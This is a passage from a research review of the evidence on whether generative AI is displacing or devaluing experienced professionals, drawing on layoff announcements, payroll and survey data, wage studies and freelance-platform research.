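Some evidence supports drawing the line at 55. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) estimates from a January 2024 US government survey that 3.95% of displaced workers aged 20 to 34 had left the labour force, compared with 6.41% of those aged 35 to 54 and 18.34% of those aged 55 to 67. These figures exclude anyone who had neither received unemployment insurance nor done paid work since losing their job, so the true rates are probably higher. Still, on this measure people in mid-career are much closer to the young than to those near retirement. Age may matter sooner for earnings in the next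 job, which this measure does not cover.

Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on an earlier draft, also objects that the index doesn't measure whether workers could adapt to the new version of their own job. The patent study, which Papanikolaou co-wrote with Kogan, found that workers already in an occupation can lose out even when it grows. In that case, the index would rank them as adaptable. Papanikolaou also suggests counting home equity, since many households save that way, and weighting each component by how much it reduces the harm of displacement.

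Manning and Aguirre accept that people within an occupation differ, and call for research on individuals. They weighted the components equally because this is simple and transparent. They also tried other ways of combining them and other age measures, including the share of workers under 25. Exposure and capacity remained positively correlated, and the most vulnerable workers were still mainly clerical. The scores of single occupations are more sensitive to such choices, so the exact rank of accountants, for example, is less reliable.

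The index also only ranks workers against each other, so half the workforce is above the median however hard it is to find a job. The 26.5 million are better placed than most other Americans would be, but they could all still suffer large losses if the whole job market is bad.

### Whether the nearest jobs are just as exposed

In the example above, the financial analyst's closest match was market research, which is little help if AI is also reducing demand for market researchers. The transferability formula favours occupations that the government expects to grow, but it does not account for their exposure to AI.

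Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, tested whether exposed occupations require similar skills. Fan mapped 306 occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, and had ChatGPT judge which of 19,200 work tasks AI could do. The exposed tasks clustered in occupations that rely on cognitive skill. A data analyst could move most easily into financial analysis or market research, which are about as exposed as data analysis. Management is less exposed, but the skills it requires are less similar to a data analyst's.

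Estimates of how readily people change occupation come from the way employment and wages responded to earlier automation, between 1980 and 2010. If pay in one cognitive occupation rises by 1% relative to another, its relative employment rises by about 4.8%. Between occupations that rely on different kinds of skill, the increase is only about 1.1%. About two thirds of movement is among occupations that use the same kind of skill. Professionals can therefore move quite readily, but mostly to jobs that AI can also do.

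Fan calculates that workers hurt by earlier automation recovered only 20% of their lost wages by changing occupation, compared with the 30% that a standard model ignoring skill distance would predict. That automation mostly hit manual jobs, whose skills transfer worst. Fan expects people in cognitive jobs to have better prospects, though the clustering would still limit them.

Data on how people use AI point the same way. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) compares the importance of each skill in 744 occupations with actual AI use in those occupations, as recorded by the AI company Anthropic. AI use is higher in occupations where programming (a correlation of 0.455), reading comprehension (0.372) and writing (0.369) matter more, and lower where operating and controlling equipment matters more (−0.456). An editor who looks for another job that rewards reading and writing will therefore tend to find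 one that is also exposed. But these correlations are moderate, and the editor can look for exceptions.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that maps occupations as a network, linked by the work activities they share. Highly exposed occupations that are central to the network share activities with many others. These links could make it easier for workers to change occupation, or they could spread the damage to the linked occupations.

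*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song and colleagues, follows Americans who left highly exposed occupations between 2018 and 2024. Among those who left an occupation with declining projected employment, 38% went into another declining one and about 28% into a growing one. Song and colleagues also report that the odds of moving to a declining occupation were 5.2 times the odds of moving to a growing one. That ratio is relative to the choices of people leaving stable occupations and adjusts for the size of the destinations, so it does not mean that five times as many people moved to a declining occupation.

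Workers who leave a declining occupation are more likely to move to a better-paid one if they choose a growing occupation. Among white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school education, a move from a declining to a growing occupation had an estimated 43% chance of leading to one with median pay at least 5% higher, compared with 30% for a move to another declining occupation. These estimates may not fit professionals with degrees. The workers had some choice about where to go, and many still moved to occupations with poor prospects.

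Manning and colleagues largely agree with the critics about clustering. They say the index is most informative when a worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable. If AI affects a group of related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than any of the worker's own characteristics.

### Past declines were slow

An occupation that loses 25% of its jobs over three decades shrinks by about 1% a year. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of the workers in a typical occupation retire each year, so employers could make those cuts without laying anyone off. If the same loss took three years, the occupation would shrink by about 9% a year, and retirements would cover only part of the decline.

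Fan simulates a fast case, in which AI's effect by 2030 is as large as the cumulative effect of automation since 1985. When change was slow, as it has been historically, movement between occupations absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand. In the fast case it absorbs less than one third at first, and wages fall sharply. Foreseeing the change helps workers little, because the occupations they might move to face similar threats.

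Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this limit of their evidence, most of which comes from local layoffs and plant closures. If many displaced clerks went into child care, for example, they would change the prospects of everyone in that field, even though AI can do little of the work. And if AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, a professional whose skills now transfer widely could find that few employers want those skills. Savings would still help that person pay the bills.

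## Whether experienced professionals are losing work to AI now

It is unclear how many experienced professionals have lost jobs to AI so far, because the available figures seem to conflict. Payroll records show steady numbers of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI. Household surveys suggest that people over 55 are moving from those occupations into unemployment more often than they used to, and that people over 35 who lose an exposed job take longer to find another.

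### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's figures. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began tracking it as a separate reason.

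AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government accounted for more than half of that drop, as its announced cuts fell from nearly 300,000 to about 24,000.

The monthly counts also vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than sixteen times October's number. AI can't have improved that much in a month, so the jump must mostly reflect when a few large employers made their announcements. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI and link it to long-term plans. Procter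 & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ordinary turnover could cover much of that, so many of the announced cuts may not displace anyone.

The announcements do show which industries expect to need fewer people. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. News organisations, which employ many editors, have announced 2,450 cuts this year, 9% more than last year.

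The announcements are weak evidence of what caused a layoff. An employer with falling sales may blame AI because investors like to hear about efficiency, while another may leave AI out to avoid upsetting the remaining staff. The counts leave out jobs that employers decide never to advertise. They also don't include the age or occupation of the people affected, so they can't be used to tell how many were experienced professionals.

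Workers' own explanations are no more reliable than employers'. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% of them, fewer than forty people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of the US workforce would be more than four million people, about twenty times the number of cuts employers have attributed to AI. Employers probably report too few cases, and workers probably report too many because people who have just lost a job often don't know why.

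### Payroll headcounts by age

Payroll records show changes in employment regardless of employers' motives. ADP runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure scores, divided them into fifths, and compared how the number of employees in each age group changed after the release of ChatGPT.

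Overall employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young employees than if they had kept pace with the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The number of employees aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, similar to the growth in less exposed occupations.

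The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that ADP has served since 2018. A figure of −5 would mean employment grew five percentage points less in the most exposed occupations. The last column adjusts for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates, how many of its workers have degrees and how much of its work people can do from home.

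| Age | Gap in employment growth (points) | 95% range | Gap after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11.3 to +1.7 | −4.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7.3 to +4.5 | −3.1 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −6.0 to +6.2 | +1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −3.2 to +9.4 | +0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −6.6 to +4.8 | −2.9 |

*Source: Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The ranges follow from their standard errors.*

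The estimated changes in employment for people over 35 are all close to zero, but the ranges around them are wide. The ranges exclude a loss anywhere near as large as the one among the youngest workers, but employment of 35- to 40-year-olds in exposed occupations could still have fallen by 5% relative to other occupations.

Employees aged 35 to 40 may already be slightly affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, which separate conversations in which the AI does a task (automating use) from those in which it helps a person do it (helping use). They estimated how employment changed in occupations with more of each. Among employees aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with 8% to 10% lower employment. Among those aged 35 to 40, employment was 1.4% or 1.8% lower, depending on the release of the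 usage data, and only the larger estimate, from the more recent release, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Automating use had no clear effect from age 41 upwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in helping use was associated with 2.4% more employees aged 41 to 49 and about 1.5% more aged 50 and over.

The number of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from the work experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires. This fits the argument that AI complements experience. But the researchers call the pattern suggestive, since occupations that demand long experience differ from others in many ways.

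Employers could also be cutting experienced people's pay instead of their jobs. Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay adjusted for inflation grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, for both older and younger workers. But among new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people in exposed jobs. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up most of the variable pay of well-paid professionals, so these figures would not show cuts to them.

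### What weakens the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe what happened and do not claim that AI caused it. Among young workers, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on other occupations during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so part of the decline is the end of a boom. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the young workers' gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. It is hard to know whether that adjustment is right. AI may be best at the knowledge universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes some of AI's own effect. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates.

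The payroll figures also differ from a national household survey, which showed a gap of about 2 points among the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives three reasons for still suspecting AI. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, young workers' relative employment is now well below its pre-pandemic level, and the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

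Most of these doubts concern how much of the young workers' loss is due to AI. For experienced workers, the more serious problem is that the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and these tend to grow faster than others. If a small publisher closes and its 48-year-old editor loses her job, the sample includes neither. Letting firms enter and leave the sample gave similar results, but ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer.

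### More people over 55 are leaving exposed jobs

Household surveys keep tracking people after they leave a job, including those whose employer has closed. The brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Interviewers question each household for four months, stop for eight, and return for another four. The Center took workers aged 55 and over at the end of their first four months and checked whether they were still working a year later. The sample starts in January 2014 and ends with people first observed in April 2025. It excludes exits during the pandemic and people whose year between interviews straddled the launch of ChatGPT.

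Before ChatGPT's release, older people in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than those in other jobs, even after allowing for education, pay and other characteristics. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which people can do to a later age than painting or building. Since ChatGPT's release, exits from exposed jobs have risen relative to exits from other jobs, nearly closing the gap.

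The brief converts this change into predictions for particular occupations. For computer programmers, the predicted chance of being out of work a year later rises from 8.7% to 11.1%. For painters, it rises from 13.5% to 13.7%, so it remains higher than for programmers. These predictions apply the estimated average effect of exposure to a typical programmer or painter, so they don't measure how many programmers actually stopped working.

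The extra exits were mainly into unemployment. The number of people who had left the labour force, including those who had retired, did not rise significantly. Diamant's (2026) news report, *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds*, therefore puts too much emphasis on retirement. Some of those who can't find work may later retire, but most of the extra exits so far look like job losses or people quitting without another job to go to.

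The rise might have causes other than AI. The Boston researchers mention cuts in government research funding, which may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. They also say the boom in AI start-ups may be supporting some of these jobs for now, in which case the estimate is too low. The brief can't show whether 45-year-olds are leaving exposed jobs more often.

### Job searches are longer after losing an exposed job

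A Goldman Sachs analysis published in late October 2026 does include younger people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that the bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the federal survey of displaced workers, which asks people every two years about jobs they lost involuntarily in the previous three years. Mei had data on more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, and compared those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers.

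The people from exposed jobs took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Their return to full-time work took about five weeks longer if they were 35 or over and about three weeks longer if they were younger. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime. Mei describes the effects as similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology.

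Goldman's "AI-displaced" workers are people who lost a job in an occupation exposed to AI, whatever the reason. An accountant whose firm closed because its owner retired would count. These workers' longer job searches may mean that AI is reducing the number of openings or that white-collar hiring is slow, but they don't show that AI took the original jobs.

The figures also rest on a small part of the sample, because it covers ten years of job losses and only people who lost an exposed job from 2025 onwards count as AI-displaced. Splitting that group at age 35 makes it smaller still, so the two-week difference between the age groups is less certain than the overall delay. The latest survey took place in January 2026, when anyone displaced in 2025 had been looking for work for about a year at most, so the one-year unemployment figure probably rests on people who lost their jobs early in 2025.

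Some evidence from California points to layoffs among experienced workers. *New report claims older, more educated tech workers could be most at risk* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which AI-related unemployment falls disproportionately on higher-level and more educated technology workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of Californian unemployment insurance claims that found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. They call that evidence suggestive, but they find no rise in departures from exposed occupations in their own national data.

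### How headcounts can hold steady while more people lose work

Payroll headcounts measure how many people hold a job, while the surveys track what happens to people who leave one. Both can be right because a headcount depends on hiring, resignations, retirements and layoffs together.

Payroll data can show a steady headcount and fewer departures even when layoffs have doubled. Suppose the firms in a payroll sample employ 1,000 accountants in their forties. In a normal year 100 of them resign, usually for a better job, employers lay off 20, and the firms hire 120 others of about the same age to replace them. Then the job market weakens. Only 70 accountants resign, because there are fewer jobs to go to, and employers lay off 40. Departures fall from 120 to 110, so the firms need to hire only 110 people to keep the headcount at 1,000.

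Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI, a pattern economists call a "low hire, low fire" market. This is comfortable for people who already have a job, but it makes it harder than usual for those who lose one to find another.

A small drop in the chance of being hired makes a job search noticeably longer. If a displaced professional has a 25% chance of finding a job each month, the average search lasts 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months. At 20%, it lasts 5 months. Goldman found a difference of about one month.

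A job search that lasts five months instead of four costs each person another month's salary, but it barely affects the headcount. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 professionals lose their jobs each year. With a four-month search, about 67 of them are looking for work at any time (200 × 4 ÷ 12). With a five-month search, about 83 are. The extra 16 or 17 people are less than 0.2% of the group, which is too small to show up in the payroll estimates for mid-career workers, whose ranges are about six percentage points either way.

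The Boston result would be harder to miss in the payroll figures. If an extra 2.4% of programmers over 55 stopped working each year and no one that age replaced them, their number would fall by about 8% in three and a half years. But programmers are an extreme case, and the loss would be much smaller in the average exposed occupation. Some who leave also find other programming jobs, or employers replace them with someone else over 55. The payroll figures for people aged 50 and over are consistent with a loss of that smaller size.

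American evidence suggests that AI has so far reduced the number of experienced professionals by at most a few percent, if at all. It also suggests that losing a job in an occupation exposed to AI now has worse consequences, especially for older workers. A 45-year-old accountant who still has a job is probably about as secure as before, but would have a harder time than usual finding another.

### The case that AI has had little effect so far

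The best evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs so far comes from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' AI use to their official pay records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, financial advisers, journalists, lawyers, marketing professionals and software developers. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, appeared in spring 2025.

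People who went on to use chatbots already earned more than non-users before chatbots existed, so comparing the two groups' pay directly would be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard asked whether the gap between the groups changed after November 2022. It had not changed by December 2024. They can rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day.

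The most relevant evidence for mid-career professionals comes from people who already had jobs before chatbots arrived. The Danish records follow these people even if they leave their workplace. After chatbots arrived, those at workplaces that encourage chatbot use worked as many hours and changed occupation as often as those at other workplaces. The main weakness of the ADP headcounts is that they can't show what happened to people who left.

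Early-career jobs have also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could account for at most 0.14 of the 0.6-point decline in young workers' share of employment. They conclude that other causes, such as the state of the economy, probably explain most of the decline.

Chatbots are changing the work people do. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promote AI have taken on new tasks, such as checking the output or writing rules for its use, and 85% of users say they use the time they save to do other work. This is a reason to expect that any changes in pay and employment will come later. Humlum argues that looking only at headline employment and wages misses what is happening.

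The Danish comparison would show no effect if employers that have not adopted AI also stopped hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, since both groups would then change together. Humlum and Vestergaard discuss this and think such spillovers are small, partly because nearly all non-users say that AI has not affected their earnings. The data also end in December 2024, when most users still asked a chatbot for help with single tasks, so they do not cover the much longer pieces of work that AI can now carry out without supervision.

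Job advertisements can also be read as support for the small-effects view. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, which draws on 188 million American postings up to June 2025, finds that employers began shifting their hiring away from jobs more exposed to AI in the second half of 2023. This happened at both senior and junior levels, but senior jobs adjusted earlier. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect junior postings to move first. Some economists think the fall in entry-level hiring reflects broader economic conditions, and a general slowdown in white-collar hiring would affect every level.

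The same result is less reassuring for someone who has just lost a senior job. About 71% of the change in senior postings came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, with fewer in lines of work exposed to AI. Most of the rest came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. An experienced analyst looking for a job like the old one may therefore find that the field accounts for a smaller share of vacancies, whether because of AI or the economy. That would also help explain the longer job searches Goldman reported.

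### How much the "no effect" results can rule out

Several American studies have compared occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones and found no clear difference in employment. Such a result means little if the study could not have detected a realistic effect. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (November 2026), Meng and Chen ask how much displacement could have happened without these studies detecting it.

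Meng and Chen start from how much people use AI. American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. By that account, an hour with AI saves a little over twenty minutes. In the worst case, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employers would cut a minute of employment for every minute saved, so an hour of AI use would remove about 0.36 hours of employment.

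They then reran two of the American comparisons using the Current Population Survey, one by the Budget Lab at Yale University and the other by Bharat Chandar, who also worked on the ADP study. For each, they calculated the largest job loss per hour of AI use consistent with the result.

| Comparison | Largest loss the data allow | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
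| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

*Source: Meng and Chen. Each figure is the loss of employment per unit of working time spent with AI.*

In both cases, the data are consistent with a larger job loss than the worst case, in which employers turned all the time AI saved into job cuts. These studies would have reported no clear effect even if that had happened.

The best estimate from the Budget Lab figures is that employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the others, with a range from a 5.0% fall to a 7.6% rise. A rough calculation from Meng and Chen's numbers suggests that full conversion would have produced a relative fall of about 4.6%, which is within that range.

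None of this shows that employers cut jobs. The best estimates in both comparisons are slightly above zero, and a similar check on unemployment gave much the same result. The unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers widened by 0.21 percentage points after ChatGPT, but it had widened by 0.31 points in a comparable period from 2015 to 2019, so a change of this size can arise without AI.

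The Danish study is more precise, but it has the same problem with total employment. Encouragement raises the share of workers using chatbots by about 35 percentage points, and users save about 3% of their time. If employers turned all of that into job cuts, total hours at those workplaces would fall by about 1%, but Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out only changes of more than 2%. Their results for young workers are more informative because they measured young workers' share of jobs more precisely. Meng and Chen calculate that if only young people lost jobs, the losses could be at most about a third of the time saved.

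To get their figures, Meng and Chen assume that workers in more exposed occupations use AI in proportion to their exposure, and that employers in every occupation respond in the same way. They also made several choices after seeing the results. In an earlier version, one variant of the Budget Lab comparison ruled out full conversion. After they ran many more simulations, it no longer did, because the largest loss was 0.38, above the worst case of 0.36. The margins are narrow enough that a slightly better survey could settle the question either way.

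The calculation also covers workers of all ages. If the losses so far have fallen mainly on people in their twenties, as the ADP data suggest, mid-career workers account for less of the total. But losses of 2% or 3% among professionals in their forties would be too small for any of these American studies to detect. Meng and Chen recommend that researchers publish how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI, alongside the employment figures. Researchers would also need to break both down by age to tell whether mid-career professionals are losing work to AI.

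## Whether experience keeps its value as AI improves

A professional can keep the same job for years while the extra pay for experience shrinks, and headcounts won't show the change. Better evidence comes from pay records and from experiments in which people of different ability do the same work with AI. Freelance websites also help, because clients there choose between beginners and veterans for each project.

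### Who gains most from AI help

In the best-known early study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond looked at customer-support agents whose employer, before ChatGPT's release, gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The researchers think the tool had learned the best agents' habits from past conversations and passed them on to everyone else, which fits Autor and Thompson's view that AI can pick up tacit knowledge.

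Experiments from 2026 had similar results, with some complications. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone did better with the assistant, and people with less education gained much more. A gap between the groups remained, partly because the better educated used the assistant somewhat more effectively. In a later exercise without AI, education still made a difference.

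Skill at using AI can matter more than knowing the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. Neither university grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited most from the model. The best predictor was how well a person could get useful answers from it, filter them and check them. People who did this badly gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving everyone a diagram of the main concepts narrowed the spread of results.

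This could hurt a veteran who is slow to learn the new tools and help one who is good at spotting mistakes. But neither 2026 experiment compared beginners with people who had spent twenty years in an occupation. Anand and Idan's participants stood in for early-career workers, and Gálvez and Lombardi compared people with different levels of education. Both experiments were also short exercises outside a workplace. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes such experiments as good at isolating a cause but less informative about real working conditions. The customer-support study took place at work, but people can learn that job in months, while an auditor may need ten years to develop good judgement.

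### How experts can lose when everyone works faster

Clients and employers pay extra for an experienced person partly because that person produces more or better work than a beginner. If AI helps beginners more than it helps experienced people, that difference shrinks, and so does the reason to pay extra.

Suppose a novice analyst writes 10 reports a month and an experienced one writes 15, and clients pay $400 for each. Suppose AI then raises the novice's output by 40% and the experienced analyst's by 10%. With more reports on the market, the price may fall.

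| | Before AI | With AI, price unchanged | With AI, price down 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 reports, $4,000 | 14 reports, $5,600 | 14 reports, $4,760 |
| Experienced analyst | 15 reports, $6,000 | 16.5 reports, $6,600 | 16.5 reports, $5,610 |
| Premium for experience | 50% | 18% | 18% |

The experienced analyst's premium over the novice falls from 50% to 18% whatever happens to the price of their output. In this example, a price fall of more than about 9% leaves the experienced analyst poorer, because the analyst's output has risen by only a tenth. The novice earns more than before even after a 15% fall.

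*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that experienced mid-level professionals in general can lose the scarcity that supported their higher pay, even if their occupation employs as many people as before. The argument is weaker where mistakes are expensive, where outsiders can't easily judge the expertise, where the law makes a human responsible, or where buyers care that a person did the work. Several of these conditions apply to an experienced auditor, but almost none apply to a copywriter who writes product descriptions.

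The example also assumes that pay follows output, as it roughly does for freelancers. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a smaller premium for employees would probably show up first in offers to new hires.

### Pay in exposed occupations

The most encouraging evidence for experienced workers comes from Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026. Davis compared the pay of experienced and entry-level workers in 205 US occupations. The median premium for experience was 40%. It was under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and over 100% for lawyers, credit analysts, insurance underwriters and marketing specialists. Davis treats a high premium as a sign that a job depends on tacit knowledge.

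Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI alone and pay growth after 2022, but did find one after allowing the effect to depend on the premium for experience. In an occupation with no premium, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium, the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 90th percentile, pay growth was about 0.2 points higher. A straight line through the first two estimates suggests that the association changes from negative to positive at a premium of just under 50%.

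These effects are small, and they are averages across whole occupations. If firms hire fewer juniors, average pay rises even when nobody gets a raise. In an occupation where 20% of workers are juniors earning $60,000 and the rest earn $100,000, average pay is $92,000. If the junior share falls to 15%, the average rises 2.2% to $94,000. ADP payroll records show that employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in exposed occupations, so a smaller share of juniors could explain some of the pattern Davis found.

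Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, report a gloomier result for exposed occupations, though seniority still helps. They compared jobs within the same industry or firm, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. In government data for 2025, median hourly pay in a highly exposed occupation (the 90th percentile), relative to a little-exposed one (the 10th percentile), was 4.9% lower than it would have been without the change since 2022. They found no detectable change in employment.

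Azar and colleagues then used a large database of online professional profiles to look at starting pay for new positions up to June 2026. Starting pay fell by 10.8% over the same range of exposure. The results by rank, which they estimated separately, were smaller:

| Rank of the new position | Change in starting pay by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Junior | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |

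*Source: Azar and colleagues.*

Azar and colleagues could separate rank from age because many people over forty hold junior positions. Junior pay fell in all three of their age groups (22 to 30, 31 to 40 and 41 to 70), with the largest estimated fall in the oldest. Mid-level pay fell mostly among people under forty, and senior pay showed no clear decline at any age. A 48-year-old finance manager who moves to another senior finance post therefore seems to be offered about as much as before, while one who takes a junior position in a new field joins the group with the largest estimated losses. Older juniors may lose most because they find it harder to move elsewhere, but the data can't show whether this is the reason.

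The rate at which workers in highly exposed jobs left for another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Total departures fell at every combination of rank and age, including among senior workers. Workers also became less likely to leave a firm because of low pay. Many people get their largest raises by changing employer or threatening to, so a senior professional may lose bargaining power before losing any pay.

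The size of these estimates is less certain than their direction. In the government data, removing the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable cuts the pay effect to about a quarter of its size. Most starting salaries in the database are also estimates based on job titles, locations and other information, although the fall appears in advertised salaries too. Azar and colleagues controlled for remote work and shocks to particular firms, but some other change since 2022 could still have hit exposed occupations harder.

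Knowing how to use AI helps individual workers more than it helps their occupation as a whole. Workers who list AI skills on their profiles have starting pay about 8% to 9% higher than similar colleagues who don't. But average starting pay falls in occupations where more workers report these skills.

College degrees, like experience, may be losing value. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) includes the abstract of a second paper by the same three economists. They estimate that US graduates earned about 87% more than non-graduates in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026 (log premiums of 0.626 and 0.575). They link roughly 28% of the drop to AI exposure without claiming that AI caused it, and the blogger who posted the abstract doubts that it did. Most mid-career professionals have a degree, so a lower degree premium would affect them even if the premium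 for experience held.

### Established freelancers in writing, translation and design

Freelancers sell single pieces of work, so clients can immediately replace them with AI or a cheaper person. The first careful study, by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, used records from the freelance site Upwork. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers who did text work such as copyediting and proofreading won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Designers and illustrators had losses of the same size after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared.

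Within the same occupation, freelancers with better ratings and stronger work histories lost more. Kogan and colleagues similarly found that labour-augmenting technology hurt the best-paid incumbents most. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a release from the publisher of the study, also reports the steepest declines among high earners. The study's data covered only six to eight months after each launch, too short a period to show whether top freelancers would recover.

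Credentials and ratings seem to have lost some of their value to freelancers in fields exposed to AI. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. They measured how well a freelancer's credentials, ratings and self-description predicted who got hired, and compared exposed fields, such as translation and writing, with fields such as photography. In the exposed fields, these signals became about 7.8% less important after ChatGPT, and 10.1% less important in the last year of the data. Price became slightly more important. In the most exposed work, cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period.

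The hiring advantage of freelancers with strong records shrank by 10.3%, so about nine tenths of it remained more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang also can't fully separate a change in clients' preferences from a change in the jobs clients post. If clients now keep the difficult jobs in-house and post the simple ones, credentials would matter less even if clients' preferences hadn't changed.

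Fewer jobs are on offer. The Decoder reports a study of advertisements from 2021 to 2023, which found that postings for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17% relative to work that depends on manual skills after image generators appeared. On Upwork, postings for writing fell by a further 32% in 2025 and those for translation by 20%, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Businesses are also leaving freelance platforms. Mediabistro cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that more than half of the firms that paid for these platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025.

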